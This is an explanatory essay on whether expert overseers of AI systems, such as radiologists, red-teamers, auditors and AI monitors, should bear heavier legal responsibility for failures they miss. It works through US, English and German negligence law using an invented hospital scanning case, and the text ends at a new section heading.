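# Whether expert overseers should bear heavier responsibility for AI failures they could detect

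## Who oversees AI systems, and what being responsible for a missed failure means

Overseeing an AI system means looking for its harmful errors and stopping them, or reporting them to someone who can. People do much of this work, including doctors who check a diagnostic program's findings, testers whom a developer pays to break its product, and auditors who compare a company's practices with a published standard. Other AI systems do some of it too. An *overseer* here is anyone or anything assigned this work. A *missed failure* is a harmful AI error that an overseer was assigned to look for but did not stop or report.

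Overseers differ a great deal in skill. A chest radiologist with twenty years' experience may immediately see what a newly qualified doctor would miss, and it seems natural to hold the specialist more responsible when she misses it. But a rule that does this could penalize people for their expertise and drive skilled people out of the work that needs them. Whether experts should bear heavier responsibility also depends on what "responsible" means, since medical boards, regulators and courts each use the word differently.

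### Four overseers of one hospital tool

An invented case shows who the overseers are. A hospital buys a program that reads chest CT scans and marks spots that could be early lung cancer. One of the hospital's scanners is an old model, and the program misses small tumours more often on its grainier images. A patient goes through that scanner and the program marks nothing. Fourteen months later, a doctor diagnoses a cancer that was visible on the original scan.

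A radiologist on the hospital's staff, the *human reviewer*, had looked at the scan alongside the program's output, agreed that it was clear and signed the report. Before launch, a *red-teamer*, a specialist who deliberately provokes failures, had spent three weeks feeding the program damaged and unusual images, but none from that make of scanner. An *auditor* had certified the program after reading the developer's test results, which included only a few images from the old scanner model. The hospital also runs an *AI monitor*, a second program that compares the first one's findings with past patterns and raises an alert when they drift. The monitor had recorded a fall in positive findings from the old scanner, but it was too small to cross the alert threshold the hospital's engineers had set.

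| Overseer | Who pays | What it can examine | Power to stop the program | Contact with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The hospital | The scan, the output and the patient's record | Can ignore the output for this patient; cannot withdraw the program | Reports on a named person with a history |
| Red-teamer | The developer | A pre-launch version, for a few weeks | None; the developer decides what to fix | None |
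| Auditor | The developer | Whatever documents, tests and staff the contract opens | Can refuse a certificate | None, though patients depend on the certificate |
| AI monitor | The hospital, as a running cost | Every scan result, but only the signals engineers chose | Raises alerts; halts the program only if engineers gave it that power | Handles the patient's data |

The radiologist works closest to the patient but sees the least of how the program works, while the auditor is further from the patient and sees more of the program. What an auditor can find depends largely on its access. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) imagine an insurer whose AI system quotes higher premiums in certain parts of town. An auditor can expose the pattern by submitting test applications. With access to the insurer's own systems, the auditor can also trace the pattern to outdated data, from years when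 those districts had many young drivers and so more reported accidents. The law can also hinder auditors whom the company has not invited. One quoted by Farley and Lansang called it the biggest barrier, because collecting public data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service.

Developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models tightly control outside assessors' access to non-public information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out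 serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible.

Unlike the red-teamer, the auditor can keep a product from sale by withholding a certificate that the law or the market demands. Scholars of financial markets call a third party with this power a *gatekeeper*. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the standard argument that gatekeepers behave well because an auditor with many clients has a reputation worth more than anything it could gain by covering for one of them. Critics reply that outsiders often cannot see when a gatekeeper has failed, and that fees from a single large client can outweigh the auditor's wider reputation. The concern about fees applies directly to the hospital case, where the developer pays the auditor.

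### The rules that create these roles

European law describes the human reviewer's role in some detail. The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and the hospital's program is almost certainly one. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a program is high-risk if it falls under one of the product-safety laws listed in the Act, which include the Medical Device Regulation, and that law requires an outside assessment. Most diagnostic imaging software meets both conditions. The auditor in the hospital case is the outside assessor, which the EU calls a *notified body*.

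Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable those people to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong.

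Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, here the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months. Unless another law required it to keep them longer, the hospital could have deleted the record of the patient's scan well before the diagnosis.

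Both articles place their duties on organisations. These organisations must equip the radiologist, and neither article penalises her for missing a tumour. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the responsibility for mitigating automation bias as split unevenly between providers and deployers.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers or police forces use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also softened a general duty on staff training, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. It did not change the wording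 of the competence requirement for overseers in Article 26.

The hospital's program may end up exempt from all of these rules. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a pending revision of EU device law would exempt medical AI from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could restore some of them later. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

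In the United States, a promise by companies has created a new auditing role. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

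The companies added dates in December. Each will form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then, each also aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

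The auditors' task is also unclear. The September accord asks them to assess controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December White House statement that has the companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This difference affects responsibility because if a model misbehaves while every control runs as designed, an auditor of controls has missed nothing, but an auditor hired to monitor safety may have missed something. The accord concerns frontier models, so it would affect the hospital only if the program's developer had built on one. Even then, the auditor would be examining the model company's controls and would have no particular reason to consider old CT scanners.

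### Blame, discipline, penalties and damages

Responsibility in the sense of *moral blame* depends on what a person knew, what she could have done and how much she cared. A radiologist who signs reports without opening the images deserves blame even when nobody is harmed. One who looks carefully at her ninetieth scan of the day but misses a faint shadow deserves much less, perhaps none.

*Professional discipline* concerns fitness to practise. A medical board can restrict or remove the radiologist's licence without finding that a patient was harmed. Red-teamers have no equivalent licence. For auditors of frontier AI, professional discipline has only been proposed. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies.

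A *regulatory penalty* punishes the breach of a public rule. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that assigns oversight to untrained staff will be in breach even if those staff never misread a scan. *Civil liability* makes one party compensate another for a loss. The patient brings the claim and receives the money.

In practice, an overseer often bears some of the four without the others. A radiologist might face her medical board but pay nothing, because employers are usually liable for their employees' wrongs (*vicarious liability*) and insurers cover employers. A red-teamer who cut corners might deserve blame but face no proceedings. Most of the argument about expertise concerns civil liability, because it requires deciding how much care an overseer should have taken and how much money is owed for falling short.

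### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under the common law of England and the United States, a patient seeking compensation usually sues for negligence and has to prove four elements.

- *Duty*: the overseer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards this patient, or towards a class of people that includes the patient. Against the radiologist this is easy. Against the auditor, who has a contract with the developer and has never heard of the patient, it is not.
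- *Breach*: the overseer's conduct fell below the *standard of care*, the conduct that the law requires of someone who owes the duty.
- *Causation*: proper care would have made a difference. If the tumour was already beyond treatment on the day of the scan, the patient may recover nothing for the cancer's progress, even from a radiologist who never opened the image.
- *Damage*: the patient suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

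That last element can exclude distress or lost standing on their own, which negligence law deals with much less readily than bodily injury or broken property. For example, in October 2023 a Microsoft system placed a poll beside a *Guardian* story about a woman's death, asking readers to guess the cause. Farley and Lansang recount that the newspaper alleged harm to its journalistic reputation.

An overseer's ability first matters in deciding breach, and the best-known attempt to define breach comes from a case about an absent overseer. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, sprang a leak and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have found the leak and asked nearby tugs to pump. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the burden of a precaution (B) was less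 than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). He held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and must bear part of the loss.

Economists usually restate the *Hand formula* in terms of what the precaution changes. Write P₀ for the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ for the probability with it. The precaution is due when

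B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

In an invented example for the hospital, a missed tumour costs a patient the equivalent of $200,000, and the program misses one in 10 of every 10,000 scans it calls clear. A specialist who takes a careful second look, at a cost of $20 in time, reduces the misses to 5 in 10,000. This prevents an expected $100 of harm per scan, so the formula requires the second look. A newly qualified doctor needs three times as long, at a cost of $60, and reduces the misses only to 8 in 10,000. The formula does not require this look, because it prevents an expected $40 of harm, which is less than it costs.

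The formula therefore requires more of the specialist, without any special rule about expertise, because taking care is easier for her and prevents more harm. It can also require a lot of distant overseers. If the auditor could have demanded more images from old scanners for $5,000, the formula required that demand as long as it had more than a 2.5% chance of sparing one patient, at any hospital, a $200,000 loss. Courts rarely have figures like these, and putting a price on a shortened life is contentious. The formula also doesn't settle whether a court should consider the abilities of this particular doctor or those of a typical one.

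Under *strict liability*, a party can be liable without having breached a duty. A manufacturer of a defective product, for example, may have to pay for the injury it causes however careful the manufacturer was. Some scholars want to apply strict liability to gatekeepers, and Langenbucher notes that, according to classical economic theory, strict liability towards third parties should give gatekeepers the best incentives. Others would keep negligence and add public supervision. Langenbucher argues that a version of strict liability from financial markets does not suit AI gatekeepers. Strict liability would also make expertise largely irrelevant to whether an overseer must pay, since an excellent radiologist and a poor one would owe the same for a tumour that neither could have seen.

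### Where expertise can add to responsibility

In negligence law, expertise can raise the *standard of care*. The court would then ask whether a competent chest specialist would have caught the tumour, so the radiologist could not defend herself by arguing that an ordinary doctor would have missed it.

Expertise can also widen the group of people to whom an overseer owes a duty. A certifying auditor claims to know what patients cannot check for themselves, which is an argument for letting patients, and not only the developer that hired the auditor, sue it.

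Expertise can also enlarge the overseer's *share of the damages*. Once a court has found several parties at fault, it might assign more of the loss to the one best able to prevent it. Expertise can matter in one of these places without mattering in the others. If the auditor owes no duty to patients, it pays this patient nothing in negligence, even if it is the most skilled of the four overseers and could have found the fault most cheaply.

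## How negligence law treats a person with special knowledge or skill

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether to judge people by their own abilities or by those of a typical person in the same position. One of the fullest recent American answers came in a case about a road accident.

On 29 May 2008, Ronald Dakter stopped his car at a junction in Elroy, Wisconsin, waiting to turn left. Dale Cavallino was coming the other way in a 65-foot semi-trailer truck. The road was wet and the trailer was empty. Dakter began his turn and the two vehicles collided, seriously injuring him. Cavallino held a commercial driving licence and had driven trucks of this kind for 31 years.

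Three safety experts told the jury how trained truck drivers behave. A retired driving instructor explained that a truck takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty. He added that, according to the training literature, drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet roads, which Cavallino had not done. A safety consultant thought Cavallino had been going too fast for a junction in the rain and had left too little space ahead. Cavallino's own expert replied that driving as slowly as the official standards require can itself be dangerous, because other drivers don't expect it.

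The judge then instructed the jury that Cavallino had to show the care, skill and judgement of a reasonable semi-truck driver, taking into account what commercial licence holders learn and know. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter, and assessed Dakter's damages at about $1.1 million. Cavallino appealed, arguing that all road users owe the same care whatever their experience, and that the instruction had held him to a higher standard than the driver he hit.

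### Two rules about expertise

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the instruction. Justice Abrahamson (2015) rested the majority's decision in *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* on two rules. The *superior knowledge rule* requires a person with special knowledge or skill to act as a reasonable person with that knowledge or skill would. The *profession or trade principle* requires anyone practising an occupation to act as a reasonable member of that occupation would.

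The superior knowledge rule depends on what the individual knows, while the profession or trade principle depends on what the job requires. A new truck driver who never learned that empty trailers are slow to stop would still fall short of the trade's standard. A veteran who has learned that a certain bend floods must slow down for it, even if most truck drivers don't know about it. Both rules can apply to the same person, so an exceptional member of a trade must use the skill she has beyond that of her colleagues. The instruction in Cavallino's case described the typical licensed driver and did not mention his 31 years on the road, but the majority held that it reflected both rules.

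The Restatements of Torts support taking a person's special knowledge or skill into account when judging negligence. In them, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law of the American states. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to. Under section 289(b) of the second Restatement (1965), a person must recognise a risk if a reasonable person with the same superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgement would recognise it. Section 12 of the third Restatement (2010) is broader. It treats skills or knowledge beyond those of most people as "circumstances to be taken into account" when a court decides whether someone was reasonably careful. On that wording, a radiologist's unusual skill bears on whether she should have seen a suspicious shadow on a scan and on what she should have done about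 it.

Section 299A of the second Restatement requires people practicing an occupation to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have, unless they have claimed to have more or less. An auditor who advertises unusual expertise in medical imaging could therefore be held to a higher standard than an equally able auditor who advertises none.

Abrahamson insisted that neither rule raises the standard of care. Everyone owes ordinary care under the circumstances, and a person's expertise is one of those circumstances, much as rain is for a driver. She quoted a leading treatise by the torts scholar Dan Dobbs, according to which a judge can tell a jury that a reasonable person uses the special knowledge she has, but not that the law holds her to a higher standard because of it.

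### The same formula with different numbers

In the hospital example, the Hand formula required a second look from the specialist but not from the newly qualified doctor. Adding a third look shows how this differs from holding the specialist to a higher standard. Suppose an expert and a generalist have each looked once at an AI system's output and could look again. The expert's time costs more, but she finds much more.

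| Extra check | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's second look | $50 | $100 | Yes |
| Generalist's second look | $25 | $20 | No |
| Expert's third look | $50 | $30 | No |

All three answers come from the same test. A higher standard would require the expert to take the third look too, spending $50 to prevent $30 of harm, which neither Restatement section requires.

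Expertise can also reduce the care required under the formula. If a specialist's first check catches nearly everything, a second might prevent only $10 of expected harm, and she could reasonably skip it. A less thorough colleague might have to check twice.

If courts applied the formula to each person's own abilities, it would excuse people for being bad at what they do, because their precautions achieve less. Courts have refused to do this since at least *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which an English farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. The farmer's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man.

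American law therefore adjusts the comparison in one direction only. If *s* is a person's own skill and *s₀* is the ordinary level for the activity or occupation, a court following the Restatements assesses the precautions of someone with skill

max(*s*, *s₀*).

A weak radiologist has to meet the ordinary level of skill, *s₀*, and an exceptional one has to make reasonable use of their own greater skill, *s*. The standard is *tailored* for people above the ordinary level and uniform for everybody else.

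### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack thought the truck-driver instruction misstated the law. In her view, the superior knowledge rule belongs in places where nobody can work without special skills, such as a pharmacy or an operating theatre. She thought all drivers should owe the same care because public roads are open to everyone, and someone with an ordinary licence may drive a large removal van while someone with a commercial licence may rarely drive a semi-truck. She cited a Wyoming decision against turning an ordinary negligence case into a malpractice case about truck driving.

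Roggensack's view would matter for AI oversight. Only qualified people can work in a hospital's reading room, so she would presumably hold a radiologist there to a radiologist's standard. But suppose a company hires two hundred people to check a chatbot's answers to customers, and one of them is a doctor. This work is more like driving, because people without special expertise can do it. Roggensack would require the doctor to take only the same care as the other reviewers, even when an answer concerns drug doses, while the majority would require her to use what she knows about drugs.

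Justice Annette Ziegler accepted the instruction for the task at hand, but wrote that it would have been wrong if Cavallino had been driving a car at the time. That limit matters to overseers with several kinds of expertise, since a red-teamer's training in chemistry should count when she tests a model for dangerous chemistry but not when she tests it for biased hiring advice. Ziegler also warned that the broad passages Abrahamson had quoted from textbooks were not Wisconsin law.

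Defence lawyers doubt that jurors can follow the majority's distinction. In *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, Hackett argues that the rule seems to raise the standard in effect, whatever the court calls it. He also accuses the majority of quoting selectively from *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931), the case it credited with bringing the rule to Wisconsin. The *Osborne* court drafted a model instruction about ordinary prudence, then added that a person with superior knowledge must use it, "so the instruction would not be applicable to such a case". The majority left out those last words, and Hackett reads them as a sign that the 1931 court had a heightened standard in mind. They could also mean only that the model instruction would have misled jurors about anyone with superior knowledge, because it told them to assume the knowledge of an ordinary reasonable person.

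The wording of the instruction did not change the outcome of Cavallino's case. An intermediate appeals court had seen "at least some danger" that jurors would understand the instruction as imposing a higher standard, but decided that any error was harmless. Roggensack also voted to uphold the verdict, partly because Cavallino's own expert had agreed that his driving was "reckless" if Dakter's account was true. Even the majority cited the notes to section 12 on how hard it is to word an instruction that keeps the two ideas separate.

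The distinction matters more when the expert has done a competent job but not her best. If the law held each expert to her personal best, a radiologist who usually finds 98% of tumours would be in breach whenever her rate slipped to 96%. If the law treats her skill as only one circumstance among several, she can point to others, such as a poor image or a long queue of urgent scans. A comment to section 289 requires people to use their superior qualities only "in a manner reasonable under the circumstances".

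The majority's approach also affects what evidence the jury hears. The trial judge allowed testimony from the three safety experts because he had decided to compare Cavallino with other truck drivers. Without that comparison, jurors might never have learned about empty trailers or the one-third rule for wet roads. An AI overseer on trial would similarly have to answer testimony about what trained people in her position know and do. For many kinds of oversight, there is little agreement yet about that.

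### English law: the job sets the standard

English law is more cautious about taking individual talent into account. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use the drugs. The judge told the jury to apply the standard of the ordinary skilled person who practises and claims to have the skill in question, and the jury found for the hospital. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts as proper, and that the court in *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998) added that the colleagues' opinion must withstand logical analysis.

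The *Bolam* test does not excuse beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver after she hit a lamp post on her third lesson and broke her instructor's kneecap. The same court considered trainee doctors in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986). A junior doctor had put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so a monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. He asked a senior registrar to check the X-ray, but the registrar missed the mistake and the baby received too much oxygen.

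Most of the judges in *Wilsher* held that the standard depends on the post a doctor fills, not on the doctor's experience. The junior doctor had met that standard by asking for help, but the registrar had not, because he should have spotted the misplaced catheter. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial over whether the oxygen had caused the baby's near-blindness, but did not disturb the reasoning about the standard. The registrar's task closely resembled an AI overseer's, because he was checking someone else's work for a visible error.

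The law therefore holds people in higher posts to a higher standard. Greater ability within the same post generally doesn't raise the standard, though actual knowledge can. In *Wimpey Construction v Poole* (1984), a construction company tried to prove its own negligence so that it could claim on its professional insurance. It argued that a client who pays for exceptionally skilled people is entitled to exceptional skill. Mr Justice Webster rejected this argument but accepted that a court must judge professionals in the light of what they actually know, even when an ordinary competent colleague would have known less.

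*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) had already applied this reasoning to employers. A tool-setter died of cancer after years of working in clothes soaked with mineral oil. The company's factory doctor knew about the danger but did not warn the workers or arrange regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the company liable and said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

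A court following the English cases would treat two radiologists in the hospital example differently. One has read a bulletin warning that the program misses small tumours on images from the old scanner. She must act on the warning, even if her colleagues never saw it. The other is unusually good at spotting faint shadows. If she misses one that a competent chest radiologist could also have missed, she has probably not fallen below the *Bolam* standard. An American court following the superior knowledge rule could treat her greater skill as a reason to find her negligent.

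Knowledge is an easier basis for extra responsibility than skill. Acting on a known warning is often a small burden, so failing to act will usually be negligent under the Hand formula. Emails and training records can also show what someone knew, but it is hard to prove how well she would have read a particular scan on a better day.

Parliament chose a different rule for company directors. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has both the general knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone doing that director's job and the director's own. The job sets a minimum, and the director's own abilities can raise the standard above it, as in the formula max(*s*, *s₀*). A machine-learning expert on a company's board may therefore have to ask questions about an AI product that an accountant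 on the same board need not. Directors owe this duty to the company, however, not to the people its products injure.

### German law and the biology student

German law starts from a standard much like *Bolam*'s. Under section 276 of the Civil Code, people are negligent if they fail to exercise the care that ordinary dealings require, and courts judge doctors by what a competent specialist in the field would do. Special knowledge (*Sonderwissen*) can raise this standard. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1987 that a doctor whose knowledge exceeds the specialist standard must use it for the patient's benefit.

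In German criminal law, Claus Roxin proposed "generalising downwards and individualising upwards", which means that less able people must meet the common standard and more able people must use the abilities they have. Günther Jakobs disagreed, using the example of a biology student who works as a waiter and recognises, from his studies, a poisonous fruit in a salad he is about to serve. Jakobs argued that botany is no part of a waiter's role, so serving the salad does not make the student responsible for the diner's death in the way a poisoner is. Most German scholars reject this conclusion because the student knows the salad could kill and can prevent the death simply by not serving it.

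The waiter is like a reviewer who is hired to correct a chatbot's grammar and recognizes, because she trained as a pharmacist, that a recommended dose is dangerous. She should report it, which would take her a minute. Requiring her to look for such errors would demand much more, because she would have to check every dose in every answer. She would be doing a pharmacist's work while being paid as a proofreader. The case for holding an overseer responsible is therefore much stronger when she already has the relevant knowledge in mind than when she would have had to do a different job to apply it.

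### Whether red-teamers and AI auditors are professionals

Radiologists belong to a profession whose members can testify about its standards, but red-teamers and AI auditors may not. The closest American precedent involves computer consultants. In 2004 Racine County, Wisconsin, hired a firm called Oracular to upgrade its payroll and finance software. By the county's account, the work was at most 34% complete on the agreed launch date and at most 53% complete when the county ended the contract 17 months later. A trial judge dismissed the county's claim because the county had not named an expert witness on the professional standards of computer consultants.

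The state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Judge Anderson (2009), in *Racine County v. Oracular Milwaukee, Inc*, held that computer consultants are not professionals in the sense used in malpractice law. He assembled eight characteristics of a profession from decisions in other courts:

- extensive formal training;
- a licence to practise;
- a code of ethics stricter than the morals of the marketplace;
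- a system of discipline for breaking the code;
- a duty to put social responsibility before financial gain;
- an obligation to behave honourably even outside work;
- a relationship of trust and confidence with clients;
- a duty to counsel and advise them.

The list does not include complexity. Anderson observed that people often learn computer skills through hands-on practice, that Wisconsin does not license consultants, and that he knew of no enforceable code of ethics for them.

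Red-teamers would do little better. Many come from computer security or machine learning and learn by doing, and no licensing body can bar them from practising. Some AI auditors are licensed accountants or lawyers, but those licences are not evidence that they can test a neural network. The accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI auditors would supply some of what is missing, including a way to discipline bad auditors. Auditors also do not fit well with the two characteristics about clients, because their value to the public depends on their independence from the company that pays them, which is hard to reconcile with being that company's trusted adviser.

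The precedent is weaker than it looks. Anderson admitted that the record contained no evidence about the occupation, and he relied partly on the judges' own experience. He also doubted that the professional label belonged in a breach-of-contract suit like the county's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds in *Racine County v. Oracular Milwaukee, Inc.* (Justice Ziegler, 2010). It reasoned that jurors could decide without expert help whether a project was late, so it took no position on the eight characteristics or on whether computer consultants are professionals.

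Five years later, the majority in Cavallino's case applied the profession or trade principle to any occupation that requires "acquired learning, and aptitude developed by special training and experience". It cited a comment to the Restatement that lists plumbers, carpenters and blacksmiths. Hackett sees a conflict with the 2009 decision, since truck drivers would arguably fail several of the eight tests. The 2015 decision is the better guide to the standard of care because it is later, comes from the higher court and deals directly with negligence. Red-teaming surely requires special training and experience. A red-teamer who owes someone a duty of care would therefore have to show the skill of a reasonable red-teamer, whether or not she belongs to a profession.

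The professional label could still affect who decides what is reasonable. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of work by the legal scholar Bryan Choi describes two possible standards for AI developers. A jury judges the conduct for itself under the ordinary reasonable-person standard, while courts enforce the AI community's customary practices under a professional standard. The same choice would arise for overseers. If red-teamers customarily spend three weeks on a medical program and never test it with old scanners, a jury applying the ordinary standard could find that custom careless, but the custom would be a strong defence under a professional standard.

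Hackett advises defence lawyers to be wary of letting a judge call their client a "professional" unless the client meets the eight tests, because jurors may expect more of a professional. The label might help a red-teamer who followed common practice, but it is currently unclear what common practice is. Red-teaming has few practitioners and its methods change rapidly, so each side could probably find a respectable expert who works the way it prefers.

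### Professionals who use AI, fail to check it or fail to use it

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English private law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on how these rules apply to unintended AI harms. The statement does not bind courts, and few AI cases have reached them, but the taskforce's statements are influential. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce said that English judges had directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce.

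The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing law is adequate. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that professionals must use AI with reasonable skill and care, as in all their work, and that the standard is based on competent members of the profession, with help from expert evidence and professional bodies' guidance. The taskforce's statement, as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), describes that standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

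Before using an AI system for clients, professionals should investigate it, make sure someone has tested it well enough for the task, and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. According to Legal Futures, the taskforce considers anyone who "fails to exercise oversight of the AI system's outputs" likely to be negligent. Oversight may include identifying and dealing with the risk of errors and biases. Mills & Reeve notes that the final statement put more emphasis on due diligence and validating outputs than the draft did.

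These requirements add a second kind of expertise to the overseer's job. Clyde & Co explains that a professional's failure to understand an AI tool well enough is likely to support an argument that she could not have used it with reasonable care. A radiologist who is superb at reading scans but knows nothing about the program's weakness on grainy images could not answer that argument by pointing to her medical skill.

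Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports three examples from the statement: a radiologist who does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours, a financial auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who does not suggest AI-assisted review to a client with a huge number of documents. The test, as Legal Futures quotes it, is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used AI. As in *Wilsher*, a more senior post brings a higher standard. The standard also changes over time, so a radiologist who could reasonably ignore a tumour-finding program in 2022 may be negligent if she ignores a better one in 2027.

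An overseer may find these duties hard to combine. If the program is more accurate than she is, she risks criticism for not using it, for accepting its errors and for overruling it when it is right. Clyde & Co concedes that liability for not using AI may be hard to reconcile with human oversight, but expects *Bolam* to remain the test in each case. English negligence law does not make the overseer liable for every error the program makes. If she reasonably relied on it and it was wrong, she can argue that she breached no duty, and the claimant may then have to pursue the developer or supplier.

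A reviewer's workload may matter as much as the wording of her duty. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) said that lawyers must never use AI's work without human checking. He also predicted that a judge with 1,000 machine-prepared decisions to consider would end up approving the recommendations because of time and cost. A court applying a "situation-specific" standard should allow for a reviewer's workload, though it might then ask why her employer gave her so many cases.

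### Whether it is fair to ask more of the able

One argument for asking more of experts is that a person who can easily prevent a serious injury, and has taken on work meant to prevent it, has less excuse for failing than someone who would have struggled. This argument directly supports the superior knowledge rule and explains why most people side against Jakobs's waiter.

A different reason is that patients and clients rely on experts to make decisions for them because they cannot check the work themselves. A passage from an earlier federal case, quoted in Anderson, justifies malpractice liability on the ground that ethical codes and licences create a trust in professionals that is not normal in the marketplace. Reliance supports a standard based on the expertise overseers claim, whatever their actual ability. An auditor that sells certificates on the strength of its expertise should be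 held to an expert's standard even if it isn't an expert. Reliance doesn't support a higher standard for a reviewer whose exceptional skill is unknown, because nobody has been led to rely on that skill.

The main objection of principle to adjusting the standard of care to each injurer's peculiarities is that it would treat the parties unequally. A Jotwell review of an article on negligence explains that one person's quirks would then set the terms on which everyone else had to live. Menlove, for example, could stack his hay badly, and his neighbours would have to protect themselves from it. On this view, treating people as equals means demanding the same care from all of them.

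The argument is much stronger against lowering the standard than against raising it. Excusing an incompetent radiologist puts her patients at risk, whereas expecting more of an exceptional one makes patients safer and places the burden on her. Dorfman (2017) argues in *Negligence and Accommodation* that the law already treats the two sides differently, applying a fixed standard to defendants and a more personal one to the people they injure. He thinks this makes them equals in substance, because a victim's bodily safety differs in kind from a defendant's freedom to act. He is mainly concerned with disability, not unusual talent. But if bodily safety is that important, it is hard to see why a defendant's equality should entitle her to withhold a skill she could use with little burden to herself.

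The exceptional radiologist has a better complaint. Suppose she and a competent colleague do the same job for the same pay, and both miss the same faint tumour. If only she has to pay damages, it is because she is usually better than he is. Yet she has probably prevented more harm over her career. Finding tumours he would have missed does not reduce her liability, and a court could use that record as evidence that she should have found this one.

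The complaint is weak against holding people in more senior posts to a higher standard. A consultant, for example, chose the post and usually gets more pay and authority with it. The complaint is also weak against a duty to act on known warnings, which requires almost no extra effort. It is strongest against judging people by personal skill beyond what their job requires, which the American rule allows and *Bolam* generally does not. American securities regulators accepted a version of the complaint when they provided that naming someone as a board's financial expert does not in itself increase that person's liability.

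It also matters whether the overseer could realistically have done what the court expects. JOLT Digest warns that strict oversight duties could turn unavoidable limits of human attention into legal violations and make the human a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. An expert is especially exposed because people can easily believe afterwards that someone so skilled must have been able to see the error. Her reputation shows what she can do with a clear image and enough time. A fair comparison would give another expert the same image, the same program output and the same few minutes.

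## When auditors, certifiers and red-teamers owe a duty to the people harmed

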